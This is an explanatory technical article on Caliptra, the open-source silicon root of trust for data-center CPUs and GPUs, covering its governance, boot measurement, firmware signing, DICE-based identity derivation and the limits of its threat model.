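# Caliptra: the open-source root of trust for data-center CPUs and GPUs

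## What a root of trust does and why four companies built a shared one

Caliptra is an open-source hardware block, with its own firmware, that chipmakers build into data-center processors. It records which code and settings a processor started with, and it holds the keys the processor can use to prove its identity remotely. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it together in October 2022 at the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that shares hardware designs for data centers. The chips are systems on a chip (SoCs), mainly CPUs and GPUs, which combine processors, memory controllers and other blocks on one piece of silicon.

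A root of trust is the part of a system whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume, because every later check depends on it. Chipmakers had roots of trust before 2022, mostly of their own private design. Caliptra's design is public, which raises the question of how much people still have to trust the company that makes the chip.

### How a server chip starts

When a server processor powers on, its working memory is empty, so it starts with a small program in read-only memory (ROM). The chipmaker builds this program into the circuits, and designers keep it short because mistakes in it can never be fixed. Its main task is to fetch a larger program, called firmware, from a storage chip on the board. Firmware is mutable, meaning the chipmaker can issue a new version. The first mutable stage sets up enough of the chip to load the next, and so on until the operating system and the customer's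 software are running.

Each boot stage controls the machine before the next one runs, so it can alter whatever it loads. An attacker who replaces an early stage can feed false information to all the later ones, including any security software in the operating system.

The defences against this use standard tools, including cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length (384 bits for SHA-384, one of the hashes built into Caliptra). Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. The holder of a private key can produce a digital signature for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder approved exactly that file.

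A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a specific device or company. The signer's key may need its own certificate, which creates a certificate chain. The chip's key is certified by a key at the chipmaker, which is certified by a root key that the chipmaker publishes and the checker already has. Fuses are memory cells in the chip that the factory can set once and never reset. They hold secrets, settings and the hashes of public keys.

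### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot uses both the signature and the fuses. The firmware image arrives with a public key and a signature. The ROM hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses, then uses the key to check the signature on the image. If either check fails, the chip does not run the image. Later stages check what they load in the same way.

This check keeps out code that the chipmaker never signed, but an old signed version with a known vulnerability can still pass unless the chip also enforces a minimum version number. The check also leaves no evidence for an outsider to inspect, so a customer who rents the server cannot tell whether it took place.

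Measured boot takes a different approach. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and puts the hash, called a measurement, into a protected register. Software cannot overwrite the register. It can only extend it, by this rule:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Every value therefore depends on all the earlier ones. A malicious third stage can enter a false measurement for the fourth, but it cannot remove the measurement of itself, because the second stage recorded that before the third ran. Measured boot only records firmware and does not block it, so a chip with tampered firmware still starts up as usual but ends with a different number in the register.

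Attestation lets a remote party check that number. The remote party sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and the root of trust signs it together with the measurements. The remote party then checks the signature, follows the certificate chain up to the chipmaker's root key, and compares the measurements with those of firmware it accepts. If they differ, it sends no data. The OCP security paper *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar Cavilla, 2022) classifies secure boot as protection and attestation as detection.

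A useful attestation has to cover a chip's configuration as well as its firmware. In the version 2.0 specification, the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the consortium that hosts Caliptra's code, gives the example of a debug feature that lets an operator read raw, unencrypted registers belonging to any customer on the machine. A chip could have that feature switched on even while running the right firmware.

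The project's slides at Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, compare Caliptra to a door that records what enters a room without regard to the décor. The comparison is fair, and it also shows a limit. A measurement identifies the firmware that was loaded, but the person checking it needs some other reason to believe that the firmware is good.

### Why cloud customers end up relying on the chipmaker

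On an ordinary rented server, cloud operator staff with enough access to the host machine can read the customer's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the customer's memory and isolates it from the operator's software, and the customer releases data, or the key to it, only after a satisfactory attestation.

A company that places an AI model on someone else's hardware risks having the model stolen. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are most of what a thief would need to run a copy, and the attestation is the main technical evidence the company has about the hardware before it sends the weights. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for OCP's October 2026 summit included a panel on moving data and models into untrusted environments, with Caliptra among the proposed means of attesting AI workloads from end to end.

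The chipmaker is a single point of trust for attestation. It designed the circuits that take the measurements, wrote the ROM, signed the firmware, arranged for a secret to go into each chip and issued the certificate for the chip's key. A serious error in any of these, or the theft of a critical key, could let an attacker produce an attestation for software that the chip is not running, and the customer would see nothing wrong with it. Moving to another cloud does not help if that cloud uses the same processors.

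Publishing the design addresses part of this by letting outsiders search the circuits and the ROM for mistakes. Publication alone does not protect the signing keys or the secrets, and it does not show that the chip in the server contains the published design.

### Private designs and chips on the motherboard

Before Caliptra, a single server could hold several chips that handled customer data but reported on themselves in very different ways. The Hot Chips slides show a machine whose CPU, accelerator, network card and management controller sit among components labelled "RoT A", "RoT B" and "No RoT". Cloud providers needed separate tools and procedures for each kind, and the slides call this variety a "massive drain" on operations and customer experience. It also affected customers directly, because tenants of a confidential machine see its measurements and have to interpret them.

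Cloud providers and server makers compensated by adding a separate security chip to the motherboard. *Caliptra*, a report from the 2022 summit by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, lists Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell among them. Microsoft had contributed its version, Cerberus, to OCP in 2017.

The weak point of a separate security chip is its wiring. A processor typically reads its firmware over a bus called SPI, and an attacker with physical access to the server can insert a device called an interposer into that line. The interposer can send the genuine firmware to the security chip and something else to the processor. The CHIPS Alliance specification assumes that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can defeat a separate chip's detection this way. Putting the root of trust inside the SoC removes the exposed wire and makes the attack much harder.

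Exposed wires alone did not require a new hardware block, however. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, and his colleague Bryan Kelly described the same weakness in the bus between a CPU and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common type of separate security chip. In the post that announced Caliptra, they also presented Project Kirkland, a joint effort with Google, Infineon and Intel that secures this bus with cryptography and needs only firmware updates. But Kirkland could not supply a common root of trust design inside the processors. A TPM relies on measurements from the CPU's boot process to protect secrets. If that process is private, outsiders cannot examine how the measurements were produced, even when the bus is secure.

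### From two sets of requirements to one design

According to SemiAnalysis, Google and Microsoft each wanted a different form of root of trust, both in their own chips and in those they bought, and AMD tried to bring the two customers together. This is the newsletter's understanding after talking to engineers at the summit, not a documented history, but it fits what AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, told reporters at the time. *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust*, in Security Boulevard, quotes him as saying the industry had been "on a path to have a number of bifurcated solutions". AMD had an obvious interest in avoiding that, since it would otherwise have had to satisfy two large customers with two designs. NVIDIA's role is less clear, because SemiAnalysis says it joined after the other three, while OCP's announcement names it as one of the four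 companies that defined the design.

The project became open source on October 18, 2022, according to its slides. That month's release consisted of a version 0.5 specification, open for comment, and initial register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the source text from which a chip's digital circuits are generated. The founders planned firmware written entirely in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Version 1.0 of the specification followed in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025.

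On December 13, 2022, the CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, announced that Caliptra had joined it. The alliance took on the RTL, the test suite and the firmware, while OCP kept the specification. The alliance already hosted VeeR, the open-source processor core at the center of Caliptra. Google and AMD were members before the move, and Microsoft and NVIDIA now joined them.

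Rob Mains, then director of the CHIPS Alliance, said in its *Developer Spotlight* (2025) that competitors would share foundational blocks because these are in effect commodities. Everyone needs the same functions, he argued, and nobody gains by reinventing them. That seems right for a root of trust, where customers pay for predictable behavior. The argument would be harder to make for the parts of a processor that determine its speed.

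### Who decides what goes in

A technical advisory committee runs the project. Under the charter that the CHIPS Alliance (2023) adopted in May 2023, each participating organization should have three employees on the committee: one to look after the RTL, one to look after the firmware, and one to vote. According to the CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slide deck, *Caliptra*, the committee consists of the four founding companies and settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. With one vote per company, three of the four must agree to a change, so it takes two to block one. Amending the charter or admitting volunteers to the committee requires a two-thirds vote, which also means three of the four companies.

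Outsiders can read everything, join the public meetings and propose code, but they cannot vote or merge anything. Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process* describes the process for large changes, such as a new hardware component or a change to the boot process. The proposer files a public request with a rationale, a test plan and a named maintainer, and the committee must approve it before anyone merges the code. Engineers from the consortium then run the tests, some in proprietary tools, and sign off on any security-critical change.

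The process is public, but only companies that make or design data-center chips have a vote, and two of them also run large clouds. The tenants who rely on the attestations have no vote, though they can inspect what the committee does, which they could not do with a private design.

The code carries the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use it, modify it and sell chips that contain it, without paying or publishing the modifications. Under the version 2.0 specification, chipmakers are meant to adopt the reference code unmodified, but the licence does not require this. The committee can instead exert influence through the trademark, whose licensing it controls. Makers must pass a trademark audit before they can claim that a product uses Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* describes a wider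 conformance or certification programme as still only being explored.

### A small block with no room for extras

The founders deliberately limited the first design to measurement, identity and attestation, leaving secure firmware updates and the recovery of a damaged system to other parts of the server. A narrow specification is easier for rivals to agree on, reuse across products and release as open source. The CHIPS Alliance also argues that leaving out update and recovery doesn't weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can trivially disable them wherever they are. That argument doesn't cover malware that arrives over the network. Update protection is valuable against such malware, so a server built around the first design has to get it elsewhere.

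Other exclusions affect the chipmaker more. Both the 0.5 and 2.0 specifications leave out fitting the block to a particular factory's process, physical countermeasures in the chip's layout, analog circuits, and testing and initialization after manufacture. The chipmaker and its contractors remain responsible for all of these, which include much of the defence against someone who probes the chip.

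The founders wanted no variation within the block. "Caliptra is not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'", AMD's Hemaprabhu Jayanna told the 2022 summit, according to SemiAnalysis. Microsoft's Kelly argued there that good security technologies decay because managers keep putting other good ideas inside the secure boundary, until the block does much more than security and is weaker for it. Kelly wanted Caliptra "very clean and lean", with no private forks and with firmware that is always open source and always signed by the device manufacturer. The machine's owner, such as a cloud provider, could add its own authorization on top of that signature.

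Three years later the wording was less strict, and the 2025 slide deck lists "Extensible and customizable by integrators" among the design principles. The two positions are compatible, at least in principle, because version 2.0 puts a second processor beside the Caliptra core for the chipmaker's own firmware. The core is still meant to be identical everywhere, and the additions that the founders wanted to keep out of it can now sit beside it.

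## How Caliptra 1.x measures a server chip's boot

Caliptra 1.x has no second processor for the chipmaker's own firmware. The chipmaker's boot code starts the chip in the usual way and sends Caliptra a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. This arrangement is called passive mode. Caliptra keeps the hashes and can later sign them for a remote party. It has to authenticate only its own firmware and does not decide whether the rest of the chip boots.

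In CHIPS Alliance's documentation for the 1.x series, the parts numbered 1.0 describe the boot sequence, and those numbered 1.1 describe the hardware and give most of the figures for its size and speed.

### A small computer inside the chip

Caliptra is a complete small computer. Its processor, VeeR EL2, is a simple 32-bit core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. Caliptra has 48 KiB of ROM, 128 KiB of memory for instructions and 128 KiB for data. Another 128 KiB forms the mailbox, a buffer that the rest of the chip uses to send commands and firmware to Caliptra.

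According to the project's Hot Chips (2023) slides, no other part of the chip can directly access the instruction and data memories, and the hardware blocks writes to the instruction memory after the ROM hands over control. An attacker who finds a bug in the running firmware therefore cannot add new instructions, but may still be able to misuse existing ones.

Dedicated circuits handle the cryptography, with engines for SHA-256 and SHA-384/512 hashing, keyed hashes (HMAC), and keys and signatures on a standard 384-bit elliptic curve. An AES engine decrypts the secrets stored in the chip's fuses. Hashing 128 KiB in software takes about 16.5 million clock cycles, or 41 milliseconds at 400 MHz. When the processor feeds the data to the SHA engine instead, it takes about 1 million cycles, or 2.5 milliseconds.

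The key vault holds the keys in 32 slots of 384 bits each. The processor has no wires for reading them. When firmware needs a signature, it gives the engine a slot number, and the hardware copies the key from that slot into the engine. When the engine computes a new key from an old one, the result goes straight into another slot. Each key also carries flags that set which engines may use it, and firmware cannot change these flags after the key is created.

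This limits the damage from a firmware bug. An attacker who takes over Caliptra's firmware may be able to request signatures with the keys still available, but cannot copy those keys and use them elsewhere after the server restarts with repaired firmware.

Someone with physical access could still try to work out a key from the power an engine draws. The designers counter this by mixing random values into the calculations. For elliptic-curve operations, the engine replaces the secret 384-bit number with a randomised 576-bit equivalent, which makes the main calculation 50% slower. In the designers' own tests, 200,000 power recordings of key generation and 20,000 of signing showed no dependence on the secret. Differences did appear in a test that varied the message, and the largest occurred while the engine was converting the message, which is public. These results apply to the reference design,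 and a chipmaker's physical layout could leak in other ways.

### From power-on to the first firmware

A cold boot, meaning a start from power-off, goes as follows:

1. The chip's power-on logic signals that the supply is stable and then releases Caliptra from reset.
2. Caliptra reads a few input wires, including one that indicates whether the chip is in debug mode. If it is, the hardware clears the secrets or replaces them with known test values.
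3. The chip copies its fuse values into Caliptra's registers and sets a "done" bit. This bit locks the registers and lets Caliptra's processor start.
4. Caliptra's ROM and the chipmaker's ROM now run side by side. Caliptra's ROM decrypts the device secret, derives the first identity keys from it, opens the mailbox and raises a ready signal. The chipmaker's ROM waits for that signal.
5. The chipmaker's ROM fetches the first piece of mutable firmware. If this is Caliptra's firmware, the ROM writes it into the mailbox and issues a load command. Caliptra's ROM then authenticates it, measures it and starts it.
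6. If the first piece is the chipmaker's own firmware, the chipmaker's ROM hashes it, sends the hash to Caliptra with a "stash measurement" command, and only then runs it.
7. Each later stage fetches, authenticates and hashes the next one, deposits the hash in Caliptra and runs it. This continues until the chip's normal software is running.

The chipmaker can load Caliptra's firmware first or start some of its own firmware before Caliptra's. Either way, Caliptra's ROM, not the chipmaker's code, measures Caliptra's firmware.

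Caliptra has no fuses of its own. In step 3, before Caliptra runs an instruction, the chipmaker's circuits or ROM supply the hash of the public key that it uses to check its own firmware, and the signal about debug mode.

To use the mailbox, a sender first reads a lock register. If the value is 0, the sender has acquired the mailbox. It then writes the command, the length and the data, sets an "execute" bit and checks a status register until the response is ready. Every bus request carries a tag identifying its sender, and the hardware ignores other senders until the current one has finished.

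Version 1.0 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* describes Caliptra as a client on the chip's internal bus that can respond to requests but cannot start a transfer. This protects the rest of the chip, because an attacker who took over Caliptra could not use it to read a customer's memory. But Caliptra also cannot read the chip's firmware in memory to check that a hash it received is correct.

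Caliptra can also fail during boot, for example from a hardware fault. The chipmaker may then reset the whole chip or, as CHIPS Alliance allows, continue without Caliptra until the next boot. A server can therefore start normally and run software without being able to attest to any of it. This is safe for customers who require a valid attestation before sending data, but not for anyone who trusts a server just because it is running.

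### Two signatures on Caliptra's firmware

Caliptra's firmware consists of two programs. The first mutable code (FMC) is a short program that runs between the ROM and the runtime firmware, and it can also contain workarounds for bugs found after the hardware is final. The runtime firmware then handles requests for as long as the chip is on. Both programs arrive in one bundle with a manifest that contains public keys, signatures and a table of hashes.

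Caliptra's ROM starts with the usual secure-boot step of checking the chipmaker's public keys against the hash from the fuses. The manifest has room for four elliptic-curve keys, and the chipmaker can revoke any of them by setting a fuse. If someone steals one signing key, the chipmaker can switch to another without replacing the chips.

The ROM then verifies the signature on the manifest's header. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each program, so one signature covers the whole bundle. Another fuse can require an additional signature using LMS, a hash-based scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

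The owner of the machine, such as a cloud provider, can sign the same bundle as well. The effect depends on whether the hash of the owner's key is in the fuses:

- If it is, and the chip passes it to Caliptra, the ROM runs only firmware that both parties have signed. The chipmaker cannot install new Caliptra firmware without the owner's agreement, and the owner cannot install any that the chipmaker has not approved.
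- If the fuses are blank, the ROM takes the owner's key from the bundle itself, keeps to it until the next cold boot and includes its hash in the measurements. A thief could then boot the machine with a different owner key, but the attestation would show the change.

The second signature lets a cloud provider veto updates to the root of trust, which takes some control away from the chipmaker. The veto doesn't cover the firmware that runs the rest of the chip.

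Each program carries a security version number, and the fuses hold the minimum allowed. The ROM does not run a program whose number is below that minimum, even if its signature is valid. This keeps out old signed versions with known vulnerabilities.

The security version number is separate from the ordinary release number. The chipmaker raises it only when older versions are dangerous, so a cloud provider can still go back to the previous release if an update causes trouble. The counters have a limited number of fuses, which nobody can reset, and the version 1.0 specification expects chipmakers to use them sparingly.

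A chipmaker can also turn off rollback protection with a fuse, for example because a separate security chip on the motherboard already provides it. Caliptra records the fuse's state in its measurements, so a remote party can at least see that the protection is off.

### Why a failed check does not lead to a repair

If Caliptra's ROM rejects a firmware bundle during a cold boot, it reports an error and leaves the chip to find a good copy, because Caliptra has no spare firmware and no access to the storage that might hold a copy.

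Caliptra's designers started from NIST SP 800-193, a US government guideline that recommends protection, detection and recovery for firmware but allows different parts of a server to provide them. They left update and recovery to the rest of the server because a physical attacker can disable those functions wherever they are implemented.

### How the registers combine measurements

Caliptra has 32 platform configuration registers (PCRs) of 384 bits each. Each PCR starts at zero, and each new measurement extends it by the usual rule for measured boot, using the SHA-384 hash.

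After three stages with measurements M1, M2 and M3, the register contains:

SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(0 followed by M1) followed by M2) followed by M3)

Real values are 96 hexadecimal digits long, so this example uses small numbers and a simplified rule. The rule is to multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. An untouched boot has the measurements 23, 58 and 11. In a second boot, an attacker has changed one detail of the second stage, which changes its measurement from 58 to 59.

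| Stage | Measurement, untouched boot | Register | Measurement, altered boot | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| First | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Second | 58 | 17 | 59 | 18 |
| Third | 11 | 29 | 11 | 36 |

The third stage is the same in both boots, but the register ends at 36 instead of 29. The order of the stages also affects the result, so swapping the second and third stages of the untouched boot would give 50.

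The toy rule has a weakness that SHA-384 is meant to prevent. The altered second stage measures the third, so it could report 4 instead of 11, and the register would still end at 29. With SHA-384, the attacker would have to find a false measurement that produces one particular 384-bit value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Caliptra's ROM uses PCR0 and PCR1 for the FMC and for its own settings, including the debug state, the rollback fuse and the hashes of the chipmaker's and owner's keys. Two chips with identical firmware therefore have different values in these registers if only one is open for debugging. The FMC uses PCR2 and PCR3 for the runtime firmware. Measurements sent through the stash command go into PCR31, and PCR4 to PCR30 are available for other measurements that the chip sends to the runtime firmware.

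According to the version 1.1 hardware specification, Caliptra's firmware can clear a PCR to zero unless earlier code has set that register's lock bit. The claim in the Hot Chips slides that PCRs can only be extended is therefore slightly too strong for the 1.x hardware. The ROM sets the lock bit for PCR0 and PCR1. Any other register is protected from clearing only if Caliptra's own code has set its lock bit. The chipmaker's firmware has no direct access to the registers and can only send measurements through the mailbox.

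### At most eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware loads

A chip may need to start other components, such as the firmware for another small controller, before it loads Caliptra's firmware. The rules require the chipmaker to stash a measurement of any security-sensitive code or configuration that the chip loads during this period. Caliptra is running only its ROM at that point, and the ROM accepts at most eight measurements.

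A PCR stays the same size no matter how many measurements are added to it. The limit on their number probably comes from the list of individual measurements that the ROM keeps and passes to the runtime firmware, since a small fixed program has to reserve space for such a list in advance.

A ninth measurement causes a fatal error, and the chip must then go without attestation until the next cold reset. This is safer than ignoring the measurement, because Caliptra would later sign a record with a gap in it, and a remote party couldn't tell that anything was missing. The chip couldn't fill the gap later, because the unrecorded code would already have run and could have altered whatever the chip was about to measure.

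The hardware enforces part of this rule by clearing the keys from the key vault when a fatal error occurs. Caliptra derives its identity keys only during a cold boot, not during a warm reset, which restarts the chip without cutting the power. A chipmaker that needs more than eight measurements can load Caliptra's firmware earlier, because the eight-measurement limit applies only to the ROM.

### Updates without a restart

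Cloud providers dislike restarting servers, so Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the chip keeps running. This complicates measurement, because a chip's starting and current firmware versions don't show what it ran in between. For example, one chip might have gone from version A to B to C, while another went directly from A to C. If B has a serious vulnerability, an attacker could have tampered with the first chip while it ran B, even though both chips started with A and now run C.

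Caliptra keeps two registers for the same firmware. PCR2 holds the measurement of the version running now, and each update replaces it. PCR3 is cumulative and covers every version run since the cold boot, so two chips running the same version can have different PCR3 values if they ran different versions earlier. To recompute PCR3, a checker also needs a log of those versions. The log needs no protection, because a missing or altered entry would produce the wrong value.

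The FMC cannot change in this way. A new FMC would need a new identity, and to create one, Caliptra would have to keep its most sensitive private keys available after boot, which the designers considered a vulnerability. During an update, the ROM checks that the FMC, the chipmaker's key and the owner's key are the same as at the last cold boot. If any of them differs, the ROM leaves the existing firmware running.

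Other components of the chip can restart or update on their own, and Caliptra keeps a counter for each. Suppose a component boots firmware A, restarts once, receives an update to B and restarts twice more. The counter is then at 4. The log has only two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2, but a checker can use them with the counter to reconstruct the sequence A, A, B, B, B.

### What it costs in area and time

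Caliptra 1.x took up 0.34 square millimetres in a June 2024 trial run that converted the RTL into logic gates for an unnamed "moderately advanced" manufacturing process. That total covers the processor, other logic, working memory and ROM, with memory alone accounting for 0.24 square millimetres. These figures come from the version 1.1 integration specification, and a finished layout or a different process would change them. Large server processors measure hundreds of square millimetres, so area is hardly a reason to leave Caliptra out.

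The delay at boot is also modest, as far as the cryptography is concerned. The designers validated the block at 400 MHz. At that speed, the elliptic-curve engine of version 1.1 needs about 2.3 milliseconds to generate a key pair, 2.3 to sign and 3.1 to verify a signature. A cold boot that ends with running firmware and a certificate chain for it involves at least these operations:

- four key pairs, at 9.1 milliseconds in total
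- three signatures on certificates, at 7.0 milliseconds
- four verifications, two for the signatures on the firmware and two for certificates that the ROM has just issued, at 12.2 milliseconds

Together they take about 28 milliseconds. About 10 milliseconds pass before the ready signal, while the chipmaker's ROM is waiting. The complete boot takes longer because Caliptra also tests its engines, hashes the firmware and possibly checks LMS signatures. The boot time also depends partly on how fast the chip can deliver the firmware to the mailbox.

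### Caliptra records what it receives

The weak point of passive mode is that Caliptra measures only its own firmware. For everything else, it receives a measurement from the chipmaker's code and cannot check it against what the chip actually runs.

In the toy example, suppose the first stage loads the altered second stage but reports 58 instead of 59. The register ends at 29, as in an untouched boot. Caliptra signs that value, so the customer accepts a machine running the attacker's code. The same happens if the first stage turns on a dangerous setting and doesn't report it.

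Caliptra's designers knew that the SoC could send it manipulated measurements. The threat model in the version 1.0 specification has a table of the assets that Caliptra should protect, the attacks on each and the countermeasures. This attack is the only one listed without a countermeasure.

How serious this is depends on the attacker. Someone who can only rewrite the firmware storage can't hide a malicious first stage. The chipmaker's ROM, which is part of the silicon, records the first stage's hash, and that hash won't match any firmware the chipmaker has released.

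The protection fails in three other cases. The chipmaker could write a ROM that sends false measurements. An attacker could find a flaw in the ROM, which no firmware update can repair, and take control before the first measurement. Or the attacker could exploit a vulnerability in an early stage that the chipmaker has signed and customers still accept. That stage's measurement is correct, but the later ones may not be, and customers can reject the machine only if they know about the vulnerability. The last case seems the most likely, since early boot firmware is larger than a ROM and changes more often.

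Some features of the 1.x series help the chipmaker's code work correctly. The chip can send data to one of Caliptra's SHA engines for hashing, and it can have the runtime firmware verify a signature. The documentation also describes a signed list of up to 127 approved firmware hashes, against which Caliptra can compare a hash that the chip submits. But the chipmaker's code chooses the data or hash to submit and decides whether to act on the result. These features therefore reduce honest mistakes but do little against boot code that an attacker controls.

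The integration specification requires the chipmaker to send Caliptra measurements of all mutable code and configuration. As evidence, it asks for a "statement of conformance" listing what the chipmaker does and does not count as mutable code and configuration. An auditor with access to the chipmaker's private boot code could check the statement for omissions, but a customer with only Caliptra's published source could not, because the private code determines what gets measured.

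## How a chip gets its identity

A remote party that receives signed measurements also needs to know that a genuine chip signed them. Caliptra proves this with a certificate chain. At every cold boot, it recomputes its private keys for the chain from the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random number that differs from chip to chip, rather than storing the keys permanently. The chipmaker has the encrypted UDS, called the UDS seed, written into the chip's fuses and signs the first certificate.

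A chip gets its identity through a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes how the chip combines its Unique Device Secret (UDS) with a hash of the first code it measures to produce a new secret, specific to that code on that chip. That code can then repeat the step for the next program. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* adds that mutable software must never have access to the UDS, a rule on which the method's security depends.

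### How the hardware decrypts the UDS

Once the chip has copied its fuse values into Caliptra's registers, Caliptra's ROM uses the AES engine to decrypt the UDS seed. The engine writes the result, the UDS, directly into the key vault. It does the same with field entropy, a second random number that the chip's owner can add after delivery. The ROM then clears the encrypted values from the registers, along with the decryption key, so no later code can repeat the decryption before the next cold boot.

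The encryption offers limited protection because the decryption key is part of the circuit design, so every chip of that type has the same key. In the version 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) advises treating any such shared key as having low value, since an attacker can get it by taking apart a single chip, whose loss won't be noticed. The encryption does keep the UDS hidden from the boot code that delivers the seed. If an attacker already has the shared key, the fuses have to protect the UDS, so the chipmaker should build them so that reading them destroys the chip.

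### Four secrets, each computed from the one before

The derivation uses HMAC, a keyed hash. Nobody can compute the result without the key, and the result doesn't reveal the key. At each step, Caliptra uses the old secret as the key and hashes whatever is new. In slightly simplified form, the four steps are:

- IDevID secret = HMAC(UDS, the label "idevid_cdi")
- LDevID secret = HMAC(HMAC(IDevID secret, the label "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy)
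- FMC alias secret = HMAC(LDevID secret, the label "alias_fmc_cdi" and the contents of PCR0)
- Runtime alias secret = HMAC(FMC alias secret, the hash of the runtime firmware)

IDevID is the chip's permanent identity, and LDevID is one the owner can refresh. The two aliases identify the FMC and the runtime firmware. PCR0 covers the FMC, the debug state, the chipmaker's and owner's keys, the firmware's security version number, and the chip's lifecycle state (unprovisioned, manufacturing or production).

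Caliptra then derives a key pair from each secret. For IDevID, the ROM applies HMAC to the secret with another label, "idevid_ecc_key", and the elliptic-curve engine turns the result into a private and a public key. Different labels let Caliptra derive several unrelated keys from one secret. Version 2.x uses this to derive a second key pair at each level, for the post-quantum signature algorithm ML-DSA.

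These labels come from CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for version 2.1, which uses a 512-bit HMAC and a 512-bit UDS. The 1.0 specification has the same four levels, but it uses a 384-bit HMAC, a 384-bit UDS and only elliptic-curve keys.

The calculation works in one direction only. Someone who learns the runtime alias secret can't work back to the FMC alias secret, but someone who learns the UDS can compute everything below it, because most of the other inputs are public. The ROM therefore deletes each secret or key as soon as it has served its purpose:

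1. It derives the IDevID secret and deletes the UDS from the key vault.
2. It derives the LDevID secret, which overwrites the IDevID secret, and deletes the field entropy.
3. It signs the LDevID certificate with the IDevID private key and deletes that key.
4. It derives the FMC alias secret, which overwrites the LDevID secret. It then signs the FMC alias certificate with the LDevID private key and deletes that key too.

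The ROM does all this before it starts any mutable code, so an attacker who takes over the FMC or the runtime firmware can't use IDevID or LDevID to certify a false identity. The FMC handles the last level similarly, keeping its own secret and private key from the runtime firmware.

### Who signs which certificate

The secrets never leave the chip, so a remote party can't repeat the derivation. It has to rely on the certificates, which contain the public keys and list the measurements used to derive those keys.

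| Certificate for | Signed with | Issued by | What the certificate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The chipmaker's key | The chipmaker, once | The chip's serial number |
| LDevID | IDevID | Caliptra's ROM | Only the new public key |
| FMC alias | LDevID | Caliptra's ROM | Hash of the FMC, hash of the settings and key hashes, debug and lifecycle flags, security version numbers |
| Runtime alias | FMC alias | FMC | Hash and security version number of the runtime firmware |
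| Attestation key | Runtime alias | Runtime firmware | PCR3 and the measurements received from the rest of the chip |

The attestation key signs the remote party's random number. The runtime firmware derives this key from its own secret and the measurements it has collected. The measurements that the chipmaker's code sends to Caliptra therefore enter the chain only at this last step, and the four identities above it cover only Caliptra's own firmware and settings.

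To keep its code small, the ROM creates certificates by copying the values that vary into fixed-length templates, rather than with a general certificate-writing program. The IDevID and LDevID certificates are valid until the last second of 9999. The alias certificates take their dates from the firmware bundle, where the owner's dates take precedence over the chipmaker's.

### Changing one byte of firmware

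If the chipmaker changes one byte of the runtime firmware, keeps the same security version number and signs the new bundle, the ROM still derives the same IDevID, LDevID and FMC alias keys at the next cold boot, because none of these keys depends on the runtime firmware's hash. The FMC then computes a different hash for the runtime firmware and derives a new runtime alias key from it. The new certificate contains the new public key and hash, and its serial number also changes because Caliptra computes it from the public key. The attestation key and its certificate change as well.

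An attacker who changes the byte without the signing keys gets no new identity at all, because the ROM rejects the bundle.

Other changes enter the chain higher up and affect everything below that point:

| Change before a cold boot | IDevID | LDevID | FMC alias | Runtime alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of the runtime firmware | Same | Same | Same | New |
| One byte of the FMC | Same | Same | New | New |
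| A different owner key | Same | Same | New | New |
| A higher security version number | Same | Same | New | New |
| New field entropy | Same | New | New | New |
| Debugging switched on | New | New | New | New |

Caliptra puts the firmware's hash into both the key and the certificate so that customers can reject certificates forged through faulty firmware. Suppose a bug in the runtime firmware lets an attacker use the runtime alias key to sign a certificate for a key on the attacker's own computer. The forged certificate chains back to the chipmaker, and repairing the chip doesn't invalidate the signature. If all versions of the firmware shared one key, customers couldn't tell the forgery from a genuine certificate issued by the repaired chip. Because each version has its own key, the forgery depends on a certificate that lists the faulty version's hash. A customer who no longer accepts that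 hash rejects the forgery, while the repaired chip can continue with a new key that the attacker never controlled.

### What happens when debugging is on

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, a chip in debug mode replaces the UDS, the field entropy and the key that decrypts them with fixed debug values, which are all ones unless the chipmaker chooses others. A chip that starts up in this mode derives an IDevID key that doesn't match its factory certificate, so its chain no longer leads to the chipmaker. With the default values, every such chip should derive the same IDevID and LDevID keys, and anyone could compute them.

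PCR0 also includes the debug state, so a change in that state changes the FMC alias. The certificate for this alias also carries a debug flag. The UDS should already have changed by this point, so this provides a second barrier in case the replacement of the secrets fails.

PCR0 also includes the lifecycle state, which distinguishes a production chip from one still in its manufacturing state with debugging locked. The debug values alone don't. The manufacturing-state chip uses its real UDS, so its IDevID and LDevID keys are the ones it will have in production (unless someone adds field entropy), and only its aliases differ. A customer can recognise such a chip by the "not secure" flag in its FMC alias certificate.

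If someone unlocks debugging after the chip has booted, Caliptra clears its secrets and keys before it opens the debug port. Only a cold boot can restore the keys or return the chip to its locked state. A draft of the version 2.1 specification lists these rules in a table of permitted transitions. The rules prevent someone from attaching a debugger to a running chip, reading the keys and then locking the chip again.

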